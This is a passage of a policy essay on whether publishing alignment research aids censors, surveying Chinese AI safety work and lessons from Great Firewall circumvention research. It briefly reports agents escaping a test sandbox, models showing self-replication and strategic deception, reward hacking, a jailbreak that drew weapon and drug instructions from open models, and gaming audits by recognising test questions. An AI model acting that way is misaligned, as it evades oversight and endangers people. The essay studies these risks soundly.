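The counting rules affect these figures considerably. According to ETO's *Documentation*, an article counts once for each country where at least one author's institution is located, so a paper by two authors in Texas and one in Tokyo counts once for the United States and once for Japan. A Chinese citizen's paper written at Stanford counts as American. ETO includes only articles with an English title or abstract, which leaves out a lot of Chinese work, and it cannot count unpublished work by companies and armies. It uses a machine-learning model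 to identify safety research, which it deliberately defines broadly. ETO warns against using the figures to decide which country is ahead.

China is less prominent in AI safety research than in AI research as a whole. According to ETO's *The state of global AI research*, China accounted for 25% of all AI articles from 2017 to 2022 and the United States for 18%, but in safety China's share was 12% and the United States' was 40%. A count of safety articles could easily miss some of the most useful alignment tools, so these shares don't establish that China depends on American safety research. For example, DeepSeek introduced GRPO in a paper about mathematics, and ByteDance's paper on verl is about running large training jobs efficiently.

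National shares of safety research depend heavily on which topics are counted. *Whose fairness?* (2026) found 389 papers on bias in AI with American authors and 60 with Chinese ones, a much wider gap than ETO's. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a survey posted on the forum LessWrong, used DeepSeek's V4 Flash to sort 55,794 papers from three leading conferences between 2019 and 2026. It classed 2,328 as safety research, and 457 of these, about a fifth, concerned alignment training. National shares of safety research may therefore be weak evidence of who develops the methods a censor would want. The survey does not divide its papers by country.

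*Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) examined almost two million AI papers and found that China now rivals the United States and the European Union in citations from abroad and in papers written with foreign co-authors. It predicts that China will take the lead in both. Foreign researchers evidently learn a good deal from Chinese work, although this study too covers AI in general.

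### If Western researchers stopped publishing

None of these records shows that anyone used a published method for censorship. China Telecom, for example, used DPO for general quality and reinforcement learning for mathematics, code and tools. But a company could also fine-tune its chatbot on official answers without citing any research. Counting citations will therefore overstate the help censors get from papers used for harmless purposes and miss any help they do not acknowledge.

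If American researchers had published nothing since 2017, Chinese developers would have lacked PPO, RLHF, DPO and Llama, and GRPO would not exist in its present form. Those developers would probably have been slower to make good chatbots, and therefore slower to make censored ones. This is the strongest historical support for the objection to publishing.

But nobody can withdraw those publications, so withholding alignment research would affect only new work, and Chinese developers already improve on each other's methods. China Telecom could repeat its entire training procedure from what is public today. If a Western laboratory kept a better version of DPO to itself, Chinese companies would lose that improvement, but they could still use the next one from ByteDance or DeepSeek.

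Even within the West, it would be hard to get researchers to stop publishing alignment research. The LessWrong survey checked which safety papers had links to a list of safety organisations and funders, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In 2019, 5 of 9 papers did, compared with only 150 of 954 in 2026. If every listed organisation had stopped publishing, about 800 of the 2026 papers would still have appeared. The survey misses some links, and one paper like DPO can matter more than hundreds of others, so such a boycott could have a larger effect than these numbers suggest. Many researchers who do not think of themselves as working on safety would still have to agree to it.

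Western developers would also lose if Chinese companies stopped publishing. Ai2, for example, could adopt GRPO because DeepSeek published it. Chinese companies have their own reasons to publish, such as attracting engineers and foreign users, and might continue even if Western ones stopped. But they might also stop, and then outsiders would know less about how Chinese chatbots are trained.

### States with fewer researchers

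The argument that China can manage without Western research applies less well to other authoritarian states. Ball and Hackemann observe that governments usually cannot develop models themselves and instead control them through the companies that do. They list Belarus among the states reportedly trying to shape AI models politically, but Belarus has no company comparable to DeepSeek that it could direct. A small team there would be unlikely to invent preference training or write its own software for it. A library that saves DeepSeek a few weeks could determine whether such a team succeeds.

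This team probably most needs a finished open model and software that runs without much expertise. Llama and TRL provide these, so withholding similar Western releases in future could hinder small states more than China. But the team could instead download Qwen3, a capable model, and retrain it with LLaMA-Factory. In many cases, the model would also come with Chinese political answers that the team might want to keep. As long as Chinese developers keep releasing such models and software, Western researchers can deny small states only whatever advantage Western tools have over Chinese ones.

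## Chinese safety research that builds on published work

Some Chinese researchers use published alignment work to study how AI systems cause harm and how to prevent it. If their research makes accidents less likely, people outside China benefit too, and anyone judging open publication has to weigh that benefit against the help that censors get.

### Why a rival's safety matters

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else and it is hard to stop anyone from using it. A published safety method fits this definition well. The case for sharing it with rivals also depends on the claim that an accident by any developer can harm people everywhere.

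Recent incidents support this claim. In *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Alex Colville, an analyst at the think tank ASPI, describes how OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) hacked out of a closed test environment and into Hugging Face. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health portal. Flaws in Chinese models can also spread abroad. According to the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, roughly 70% of the models on Hugging Face that are adapted from other models now build on Chinese ones.

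Some invented numbers show what sharing might be worth. Suppose two rival countries have five developers each, and every developer has a 2% chance per year of causing a disaster that harms everyone. One country invents a method that halves this chance for whoever uses it. If the disasters are independent, the risks are:

| Who uses the method | Chance of at least one disaster in a year |
|---|---|
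| Nobody | 18.3% |
| The five developers in the inventing country | 14.0% |
| Those five and one rival | 13.2% |
| All ten | 9.6% |

The country that invents the method gains about as much from its rivals' use of it as from its own. But publication only makes it possible for rivals to use the method, and if four of the five don't, the country misses most of the gain from their use.

### Peking University's Safe RLHF

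RLHF often combines helpfulness and harmlessness in one score, although the two can conflict. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), the Peking University team behind the BeaverTails dataset separated them, training a reward model $r$ for helpfulness and a cost model $C$ for harm. The chatbot then had to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its average cost below a limit, set here at zero:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] \le 0$$

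If the answers' average harm score is above the limit, the algorithm gives harm more weight in training, and if the score stays under the limit, it reduces that weight.

The team took preference modelling from earlier American and British work on RLHF, and the idea of a limit on unsafe behaviour from an older branch of reinforcement learning. It applied the method to Alpaca, a chatbot that Stanford researchers had made from Meta's Llama. After three rounds of training, human raters found the model more helpful and less harmful.

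A chatbot can meet a limit on average cost and still give a dangerous answer. If nine answers have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of +8, the average is −0.1, which meets the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that there is also no formal guarantee that the finished model will meet the limit even on average, and proposes a way to add one. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) goes further and requires every version of the model that runs during training to satisfy the limits, including versions that exist only to collect feedback. Other researchers can therefore improve on the Chinese method, much as the Chinese team improved on RLHF.

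It is unclear whether a Chinese company has used Safe RLHF in a product. For R1, DeepSeek trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, which looks similar to Safe RLHF. But Meta had done the same for Llama 2 a few months before the Peking University paper appeared, so DeepSeek could have got the idea from Meta or thought of it independently.

### Why alignment wears off

Another Peking University project studied why further training so easily undoes alignment. A model that predicts a text well can also compress it into fewer bits, so the researchers used compression to measure how well a model fits different collections of text. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) reports that disturbing a model, for example by training it further, changes its fit to each collection in inverse proportion to the collection's size.

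Alignment uses far less data than pre-training. If a developer used a trillion tokens for pre-training and 100 million for alignment, the model's fit to the alignment data would change about 10,000 times as much as its fit to the pre-training data. The researchers call this tendency to return to pre-training "elasticity", and found that it grew with model size and the amount of pre-training data. Their theory depends on an assumption about how the data are distributed, though, and they could not afford to track the effect throughout a model's training.

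The finding gives every developer a reason not to rely only on the last stage of training, though it isn't a technique they can adopt. Censorship refusals usually come from the same kind of post-training as safety refusals, so they should wear off just as easily.

### SafeWork-R1

Companies often worry that safety training makes a model less capable. The government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has proposed an "AI-45° Law", under which safety and capability should grow together, like a line at 45 degrees on a graph. *SafeWork-R1* (2025) describes a model the lab built to show that this is possible.

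They started with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model that handles both images and text, and trained it in stages with reinforcement learning. Programs called verifiers scored its answers against several principles. The finished model scored 46.5% higher on average than the original in safety tests, without losing general ability. It can also search for information before answering, and users can correct its written reasoning.

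The laboratory made these measurements on its own model. If others confirmed them, companies would have one less excuse for neglecting safety training. But there is no public sign that Alibaba has used the method for its commercial chatbots.

### A framework for dangerous models

In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework for the most capable ("frontier") models. Its estimate of a model's risk depends on where people will use the model, who or what might cause harm with it, and which of its abilities would make that harm possible. The framework uses a "yellow line" to mark an early warning and a "red line" to mark an unacceptable outcome.

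The laboratory then tested recent models in seven areas. According to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), none crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyber attacks or for AI research without human control. Some reasoning models crossed the yellow line for self-replication or strategic deception. In a later version (2026), the laboratory added 17 harder cyber attack scenarios and a system that pits AI attackers against AI defenders to repair software automatically.

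Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, adapted the framework to models that anyone can download. They wrote it for Concordia AI and Z.AI, the company formerly called Zhipu, which makes the GLM models. It relies heavily on published foreign research:

- From O'Brien and colleagues, it takes the finding that filtering dangerous material out of the pre-training data gives unusually durable protection.
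- From OpenAI, it takes a test in which researchers deliberately retrained an open model for biological and cyber misuse, to see how dangerous somebody else could make it.
- From the UK AI Security Institute, it takes advice on documenting a model, releasing it in stages and tracing modified copies.

Tse and colleagues conclude that a developer should judge an open model by what a well-resourced team could get it to do after removing its safeguards. The developer should also set stricter limits than for a model available only through its own service, because it cannot monitor or recall downloaded copies.

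Z.AI has already acted in line with part of this advice. It let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 first, then gave others access through its service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Of these four projects, this is the only one with a clear link to a commercial developer's behaviour. But Z.AI announced the staged release in August 2026, about three months before the open-weight framework came out, so the framework cannot have caused it. The account also comes from Z.AI itself, which helped write the document that presents the release as a good example.

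### How much research China produces

Concordia AI keeps a database of Chinese technical papers on frontier AI safety. It selects papers about the risks of advanced models and treats them separately from "content security", the Chinese term for keeping forbidden material off a service. Its count is therefore more useful for this question than broader counts such as ETO's, though it depends on Concordia AI's judgement of which papers belong.

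*The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 papers a month over six months, a large share of them by 11 research groups. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) cites later Concordia AI figures of about 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026. Chinese output has clearly grown, but we can only roughly estimate how fast, because the first figure is an average and the other two are for single months.

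Concordia AI is also involved in the field it tracks. It promotes cooperation on safety and writes frameworks with Shanghai AI Laboratory, which produced about a tenth of the papers in Concordia's database, according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*.

According to the same article, lack of money holds Chinese safety research back more than ideology does. Its author estimates that Western philanthropists give AI safety $250–600 million a year, while independent Chinese groups have almost nothing. Funding these groups from abroad is hard because a 2016 law requires foreign nonprofits to register an office in China or work through an approved partner, under the supervision of the public security authorities. Most of the work therefore happens at universities and state-backed laboratories. Poorly funded university groups benefit a lot from free papers and open models, so they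 might suffer more than Alibaba or DeepSeek if Western researchers stopped publishing.

Measured risk has not yet fallen as the number of papers has grown. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported in May 2026 that models' safeguards against misuse were improving but that safety against loss of human control was stagnating. By August, Concordia AI's risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. Some of the rise may be due to the new version of its monitoring platform that Concordia AI launched in July. The risks might have grown even faster without the research, but no one has measured that.

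### What rivals can safely share

Some safety research is too sensitive to share with a rival. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall et al., 2025) examines the risks of researchers from rival countries, such as the US and China, working together in four areas of technical safety. Cooperation might advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give the rival an opportunity to do harm.

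Tests of whether a model can help build biological or nuclear weapons raise the second problem, because they may contain state secrets. Bucknall and colleagues consider two areas more suitable: ways to verify what another developer is doing with AI, and shared protocols for safe practice. The Chinese risk framework is closest to a shared protocol, although some of its accompanying tests cover biological and chemical risks. Safe RLHF is harder to place because it reveals no state secrets but makes models more useful as well as safer.

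Their analysis concerns national security, so a research area that passes it could still help a government censor its own citizens. It also concerns cooperation between chosen partners, whereas publication gives the same knowledge to everyone, including people neither government would choose.

Researchers from rival countries have found it fairly easy to agree on what to study. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came from a meeting of more than 100 people from 11 countries in April 2025. It combines research agendas that the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others had already published, and groups the priorities into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release.

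*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) added society's ability to withstand failures and misuse to its priorities. Employees of Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind contributed to it. It describes research on managing AI's risks as often an "area of mutual interest", at least outside sensitive intellectual property, and argues that sharing much of what researchers learn would put each party at little or no competitive disadvantage. People who attend such meetings probably already favour cooperation, and the document does not bind their employers.

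Knowledge also flows from China to the United States. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* that a delegation from Concordia AI briefed technical staff at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters in October 2026.

China may share news of accidents less freely. Trivium's Kendra Schaefer expects that China might close itself off after a major security incident, as it did with COVID-19, and not share what happened. China requires companies to report serious cyber incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. Z.AI once kept a public list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found. Colville reports that the company has since removed the list and now promises to publish new findings through state databases.

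### When "safety" includes politics

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and officials use it for political control as well as for accidents. China's intelligence chief, Chen Yixin, put the regime's security first among six risks from AI in a September 2026 article, according to the Bulgarian news report *Двойният страх на Китай от изкуствения интелект* (Vesti.bg, 2026). China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) supports scientific dialogue about catastrophic risks, but warns that the party's political goals constrain Chinese scientists and companies.

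The same people sometimes work on both AI safety and censorship. Zhou Bowen, who runs Shanghai AI Laboratory, also chairs the AI safety group at TC260, the committee that wrote the political tests for chatbots. According to issue 26 of Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, his deputies include people from the national cyber emergency team and from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Issue 20 describes a report in which Alibaba presented its alignment work together with its content-screening tools.

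A person's job title therefore reveals little about what a particular project is for. The project's test questions reveal more. One can replace China with another country in each question and see whether the desired answer changes. In Shanghai AI Laboratory's evaluation, the seven areas are:

- cyber attacks
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
- uncontrolled AI research
- strategic deception
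- self-replication
- collusion

A model that can break into computers on its own is dangerous no matter which country the computers belong to. But a model can fail TC260's tests on "socialist core values" by saying something about the Communist Party that would be acceptable if it were about a foreign party.

Persuasion is the borderline case, because a government could call any convincing criticism manipulation. A persuasion evaluation is a safety test if it measures how far a model can change people's minds on any subject, but a political one if it counts only changes unwelcome to the government. Anyone with the questions and scoring rules can check which it is. The same check would work for *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a frontier-risk benchmark from several Beijing institutions.

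Training methods are harder to sort than tests, because Safe RLHF, like DPO, works with whatever labels people supply. The labels in BeaverTails cover 14 categories of harm, including "controversial topics, politics", which could apply to insults in an argument about abortion or to an accurate account of the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. The dataset is public, so outsiders can read the examples to see what the category includes.

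### From papers to products

Published safety research reduces risk only if developers use it, and Chinese developers reveal little about whether they do. The Indian Express article *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* describes a review by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released since 2021. Only 31 models had their own published safety result, and only nine had one by launch. The companies may have tested other models privately. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American developers, so the review does not show whether Chinese companies disclose less.

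Outside tests suggest that some safeguards are weak. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*, a newsletter article from China Media Project, reports that its researchers used a simple jailbreak to get accurate instructions for making fentanyl, anthrax and explosives from DeepSeek's R1. The same jailbreak worked on Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max, although OpenAI had blocked it in its own chatbot long before. Naseh and colleagues, who used no jailbreak, found that R1 reliably censored its answers on most of the political topics they tested. Because of this difference in method, the two results are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that DeepSeek put more effort into political restrictions than into stopping dangerous requests.

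A lack of published knowledge does not explain this well. The 2026 Singapore document says that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and calls for stronger incentives and accountability. China's rules create a strong incentive to pass political tests. Its latest AI safety framework mentions deceptive models and loss of control but, according to SemiAnalysis, sets no mandatory duties based on a model's capabilities. Issue 24 of *AI Safety in China* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank found insufficient safeguards against cyber misuse in most of the coding models it evaluated. The think tank also ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it considered this unlikely in the near term.

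China has no government body that clearly fills the gap. In February 2025 it launched its counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. This is a network of existing organisations, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that it did not appear to be set up to test frontier models itself.

Even a developer that applies a safety method may benefit less from it than expected. Moonshot removed dangerous cyber-related data from the training of a recent model, much as O'Brien and colleagues had done with biology data. Colville reports in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that the model still scored only a few points below Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important cyber benchmark. The result fits O'Brien and colleagues' suspicion that filtering works better on precise facts than on general abilities, since a model that programs well can probably work out much of hacking on its own.

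Companies are more likely to use safety research that also improves their products. In 2016, OpenAI researchers described an agent that learned to collect points in a boat-racing game by circling the same three targets instead of finishing the race. This is reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its developer wanted. In June 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team published a paper on reward hacking in coding agents, and concluded that it was inevitable when agents are trained for a long time towards an imperfect goal. Concordia AI's newsletter has covered DeepSeek's methods for reducing it. A coding agent that cheats on its tests writes bad software, so Alibaba and DeepSeek have good commercial reasons to work on this problem even if no regulator asks them to.

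## What internet censorship research learned about publishing

Computer scientists who study internet censorship had to decide what to publish long before alignment researchers did. They measure which websites a state blocks, work out how it blocks them, and build tools that get users past the blocks. Most of their papers are free online, so they have to assume that the censor's engineers read them, and a leak in 2025 confirmed that some do.

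### How a firewall finds a circumvention tool

China's internet censorship systems, known collectively as the Great Firewall, can block a website in several ways. When a user's computer looks up the numerical address of a forbidden site, the firewall can send back a false one. It can also drop traffic to certain addresses, or inspect passing data for forbidden names. People get around this with a proxy, a server abroad that fetches the pages for them. Virtual private networks, the Tor network and Shadowsocks, a tool popular in China, all work roughly this way. They encrypt the traffic so the firewall cannot read which pages the user wants.

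The firewall then has to find the proxies. It can watch for patterns in traffic, connect to a suspicious server to see how it responds, or pose as a user and collect the addresses that a tool gives out. Alice, Bob and colleagues found in *How China Detects and Blocks Shadowsocks* that the firewall combined the first two methods. It picked out probable Shadowsocks connections by the length and apparent randomness of the first data packet, then sent its own test messages to the server. The first check takes little enough computation to run on a lot of traffic, and the second reduces mistakes.

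Publishing a weakness in a circumvention tool can help either the tool's developers or a censor. Suppose the tool always opens a connection with a 413-byte packet. The developers can read about this and vary the length, but a censor can also read about it and block every connection that starts that way. Who benefits depends largely on who acts first. A study of a firewall's rules is less risky to publish, because the censor wrote the rules and learns mainly that outsiders have worked them out.

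### Tools that imitated Skype

In the early 2010s, several research groups tried to disguise forbidden traffic as traffic censors would hesitate to block. SkypeMorph imitated Skype calls, StegoTorus imitated ordinary web traffic, and CensorSpoofer imitated internet telephony. Houmansadr, Brubaker and Shmatikov reported in *The Parrot is Dead* (2013) that all three failed completely. Even a weak censor who saw only a small part of the network could easily tell the imitations from real traffic, and the paper described dozens of ways to do it. Real Skype software does much more than carry a call, and a convincing imitation would have to copy all of its behavior, including its errors.

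"The Parrot is Dead" listed ways to detect anti-censorship tools, but those tools were research prototypes, so censors had little to block yet. In *Research paper "The Parrot is Dead"*, a message to a Tor mailing list, Kadianakis (2013) wrote that the paper made him even more doubtful that anyone could imitate a complicated protocol without running the real software. He had started to think about disguises that would use a real browser at one end and a real web server at the other. The paper probably turned some developers away from a weak design before many people depended on it.

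Many published attacks on circumvention tools may have been of little use to censors at first, though censors could have found a use for them later. Tschantz, Afroz and colleagues (2016), in *Towards Grounding Censorship Circumvention in Empiricism*, compared the attacks that researchers studied with those that real censors used, drawing on earlier measurements, field reports and bug tickets. Researchers often concentrated on elaborate analysis of connections that were already running, whereas censors preferred methods that took fewer resources and mostly tried to detect a tool while it was setting up its connection.

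### Measuring censorship through strangers' browsers

The dispute over Encore was about danger to bystanders. *Encore* (Burnett and Feamster, 2015) described a way to measure blocking without recruiting anyone in the country concerned. The owner of an ordinary web page adds a short piece of code that makes each visitor's browser try to fetch something from another site and reports whether this worked. The visitors had not agreed to take part, and most would never have noticed.

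A person in Iran could therefore appear to have tried to open a banned site. According to *Encore*, a textbook account of the case in Bit by Bit, the researcher Bendert Zevenbergen raised this risk with the team, which then limited its tests to Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. Browsers contact these sites all the time while loading ordinary web pages, so another attempt would hardly stand out.

The programme committee of SIGCOMM, a leading conference on computer networks, accepted the paper in 2015 but printed a statement on it that called it controversial. The committee attributed much of the controversy to the lack of widely accepted ethical guidelines for experiments that measure online censorship. Lantern, which makes a circumvention tool and publishes machine-written summaries of censorship research, lists the committee's main objections:

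- People might face punishment in countries without due process.
- Most people living under censorship would be unlikely to consent.
- The requests did not reflect anything the user had wanted to do.

Narayanan and Zevenbergen later reached a milder verdict in *No Encore for Encore* (2015). They judged the benefits significant and thought the team could reduce the possible harms. They found no breach of American law but could not say the same for every country tested. They also thought the team could have been more open with the people whose browsers it used.

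Asking people for consent to test forbidden sites is not always safer for them. According to Lantern, Jones and colleagues argued in 2015 that the request draws attention to the people who receive it. Malware and advertising trackers also cause so much unexplained traffic that an unwitting user can plausibly blame them, but someone who knowingly agreed to the test loses that excuse. This argument is convenient for researchers who would rather not ask, but it could well be true for a person facing interrogation.

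### A firewall that counts bits

In early November 2021, China's firewall began to block a kind of traffic that many circumvention tools relied on. Most encrypted protocols start with a readable greeting, but Shadowsocks, VMess and obfs4 encrypt every byte, so that a censor finds no fixed pattern to search for. Wu, Sippe and colleagues, in *How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic* (2023), worked out how the firewall caught them anyway. It exempted traffic that looked familiar and treated the rest as suspect. In Lantern's summary of the study, a connection escaped if its first packet met any of five conditions:

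- Its bytes contained, on average, at most 3.4 or at least 4.6 ones among their eight bits.
- Its first six bytes or more were printable characters, such as letters and digits.
- More than half of its bytes were printable.
- It contained more than 20 printable characters in a row.
- It began like one of two common web protocols, TLS or HTTP.

The first condition relies on the randomness of encrypted data. Each bit is as likely to be a one as a zero, so a byte contains four ones on average. In a packet of 200 random bytes, the standard deviation of that average is 0.1. A fully encrypted packet would have to be six standard deviations from the mean to escape, which practically never happens. The test uses only the first packet and no machine learning, which fits the preference Tschantz and colleagues had described for methods that use few resources.

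The censor also let many suspect connections through to limit how many legitimate ones it blocked. Lantern reports that the firewall blocked a suspect connection only about 26% of the time, and each block cut that user off from that server for three minutes. A tool that made ten connections would still have had only about a 5% chance of avoiding a block. The firewall applied the rules mainly to data centres where people rent servers for proxies, and 98% of the addresses in the researchers' scan were unaffected. In the researchers' simulation on a university's traffic, the rules would have blocked about 0.6% of normal connections, which across a whole country would interrupt a great deal of legitimate business.

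Each exemption is also a way past the firewall. For example, a developer could put six printable characters at the start of the first packet. Wu and colleagues disclosed their findings and suggestions to the developers of several anti-censorship tools and say this helped millions of users evade the blocking. That is their own estimate, but the fix was easy to make and developers could send it out in an update.

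The censor could have responded by dropping the exemption for six printable characters, but in February 2023, fifteen months after the blocking began, the researchers confirmed that all the rules still held. The exemption probably protected harmless protocols that begin with readable text, in which case removing it would have blocked more ordinary traffic. Some published weaknesses last because fixing them would cause the censor other problems. By the time the researchers presented the study that August, the blocking had apparently stopped. Outsiders don't know why, but perhaps too many tools had adapted, or the censor had found something better.

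Zohaib, Zao and colleagues studied a filter that China's Great Firewall began using in April 2024 to censor QUIC, a protocol that many websites use. The filter has to decrypt the first packets of each connection, which takes so much computing that it works less well under even moderate traffic. A censor who reads this could respond by buying more hardware.

A censor can also discover a weakness without reading about it. For some years researchers exploited a flaw they named Wallbleed, which made the firewall leak parts of its memory. According to alugha's *A Tale of Two Leaks*, a description of a talk by researchers who studied the flaw, they watched the operators begin to repair it in September 2023. Within hours the researchers found a variation that still worked, and it lasted until March 2024. They did not publish the flaw until 2025. The operators may have found the mistake in their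 own code or noticed the researchers' strange queries.

### What leaked from Geedge and MESA

On 11 September 2025, an anonymous source released about 600 gigabytes of files from Geedge Networks and MESA, two organisations that help to build the Great Firewall. Geedge is a company whose chief scientist, Fang Binxing, is often called the father of the firewall, and MESA is a laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Mingshi Wu traces the close links between them in *Geedge & MESA Leak*. MESA took its name in 2012 and started deploying its main traffic-processing platform on a large scale in 2014. Geedge started in 2018, with a technical chief from MESA. Many of the laboratory's staff and students appear in the company's code records, so an idea that a MESA student reads about could easily end up in a product.

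Lantern used language models to read the text of the files and extract findings that could matter to developers of circumvention tools. It grades each finding by confidence and warns that a support ticket or a note on a code change is not a verified fact. Any finding is worth checking against the original file before it is used. Still, the two most relevant findings have the highest confidence grade, which requires an explicit source.

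One is an internal MESA survey of ways to detect circumvention tools by probing them. According to Lantern's *Bridges / private relays*, the survey covers published work on Shadowsocks, OpenVPN and Tor's unlisted entry points, called bridges, and Tschantz is among the researchers included. It also covers StegoTorus and CensorSpoofer, two of the imitation tools in *The Parrot is Dead*. Its stated purpose was to evaluate "research value and feasibility of application in real projects". This is close to direct evidence that censorship engineers read academic papers to find methods they can use.

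The other, from June 2024, is more defensive. According to Lantern, it catalogues outside research on censorship so that the engineers can find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before outsiders exploit them. It covers the main security conferences, the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, and projects such as OONI, which measures blocking with volunteers' help.

MESA's students also worked on detecting the researchers. A 2024 thesis report describes a system that recognises the measurement traffic of OONI and similar projects, for instance by flagging a computer that asks one server about 500 or more different domains. According to Lantern (2026), the aim was to reveal less about the firewall to people who study it. If the system works, a censor could ignore the measurement traffic or return false results. An AI company could similarly learn to recognise published audit questions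 and answer those frankly.

Another MESA project tried to detect Geneva, a University of Maryland program that automatically searches for ways to evade censorship. The students trained ordinary classifiers to distinguish Geneva's traffic from normal traffic and reported almost perfect results. The normal traffic came from two public research collections, CICIDS2017 from Canada and MAWI from Japan. Both the tool they targeted and the data they trained on therefore came from open research abroad, much as a censor might train a chatbot with a public preference dataset. But the near-perfect score may mean little, because Geneva's test connections were about 150 bytes long and normal ones were at least 1,000. The classifiers could have succeeded mostly by checking size, and real users who load web pages would not produce such tiny connections.

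Reading the published research did not always help people detect a circumvention tool. MESA researchers examined three public servers of webtunnel, a Tor tool that disguises its traffic as a visit to an ordinary website. They had its design and could connect to it as often as they liked, but their basic tests did not distinguish the connections from normal encrypted web traffic.

### What the leak leaves open

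None of these findings links a block in use on China's internet to a particular paper. A survey records what engineers considered, and many student projects are never deployed. The leak also covers only part of the firewall. Ablove, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak*, rebuilt and ran Geedge's main product from the leaked code and found traces of it in the Great Firewall. But Cimpanu (2026), in *Academics find source code overlaps between Geedge and China's Great Firewall*, reports that the product matched only one of the three known systems that send false answers to address lookups.

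The files also do not show what the engineers could have done without foreign research. Some of the papers they saved were Chinese. One, from MESA's parent institute, uses a neural network to identify which application produced a stream of encrypted traffic. Another, written at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in 2008, analyzes the circumvention program UltraSurf. The laboratory also learned from people's actual traffic, which is probably more useful to an engineer than most papers. Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025) reports a finding by the research group InterSecLab that MESA's students received data on internet users in Geedge's client countries.

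Those clients include Myanmar, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan. A Chinese company sold them a firewall and helped to run it from China, so they did not have to build one from academic papers. Buying was the cheapest option for a state with few engineers, and the same could be true of chatbots.

The leak revealed what censors learn from researchers, but researchers have learned at least as much from it. In *Geedge Cases*, Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues (2026) extracted 6.9 million domain names from the leak and tested them from five locations. Of the domains that were blocked, 298,955 (93.7%) were missing from the two lists researchers most often use to measure censorship. However, according to a summary of the paper, the leak does not seem to contain any blocklist in actual use, and most of the 6.9 million domains were not blocked at any of the five locations. Censors could read nearly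 everything outside researchers wrote, but after more than a decade of open research, those researchers still knew only a small part of what censors blocked.

### How researchers publish now

Internet censorship researchers still publish attacks and defences, but they are now more careful about when they publish and who might get hurt. Those who find a new form of blocking often tell the developers of affected tools before publishing, as Wu and colleagues did.

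Researchers also withhold some details, usually those that would expose a person or a server. Three of the researchers behind the Shadowsocks study signed it only as Alice, Bob and Carol. Lantern does not repost the leaked files and keeps each finding private until a person approves it. It also removes an individual's name if the finding is just as useful without it. The papers generally include the methods, because other researchers need them to check the results and developers need them to write a fix.

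Ethics review has become more formal since Encore. The SIGCOMM committee had to write its own statement in 2015 because it had few rules to apply. The Internet Society's *Proceedings of the 2025 Network and Distributed System Security Symposium* (2025) listed the members of an Ethical Review Board alongside the conference's other committees. Such boards can protect people whose computers or data a study uses, but they are less well placed to judge whether a censor will benefit from a method several years later.

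### Where the comparison with alignment breaks down

Early notice works because a flaw in a circumvention tool has a remedy and its developers can deliver it. Suppose researchers warn the developers $N$ months before publishing. The developers need $F$ months from the warning to repair the tool and get the update to users, and a censor needs $C$ months from publication to exploit the flaw. Users are then exposed for

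$$E = \max(0,\ F - N - C)$$

months. If the repair takes three months and the censor needs one, publishing without notice exposes users for two months, and two months' notice reduces this to zero. The formula assumes that the censor hasn't already found the flaw. If it has, every month of secrecy that does not speed up the repair only keeps users in the dark.

A general alignment method such as DPO has no $F$, because it contains no mistake to repair. Delaying the paper by two months delays the censor's access to the method by two months, but leaves everyone else no better protected when the paper comes out. This supports Shevlane and Dafoe's warning against applying the customs of software security to AI.

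| Practice | Flaw in a circumvention tool | General alignment method |
|---|---|---|
| Warn someone before publishing | the few teams that maintain the tool | nobody in particular, and some of the developers who could use a warning are censors |
| Wait for a repair | days to months | there is nothing to repair |
| Withhold some details | names and server addresses, which the result does not depend on | the equation or recipe, which is the result |
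| Review the ethics | protects people whose computers or data the study uses | protects paid raters, but not people whom a government later censors |

Alignment methods have more in common with research on classifying network traffic, such as the neural network in MESA's library. A company can use a traffic classifier to find malware or prioritize video calls, and a censor can use the same program to find Shadowsocks. Here too there is nobody to warn and nothing to patch. The disclosure customs for circumvention tools don't cover this case, so censorship research offers no tested rule for publishing general methods. But the leak is a warning that censors collect such work.

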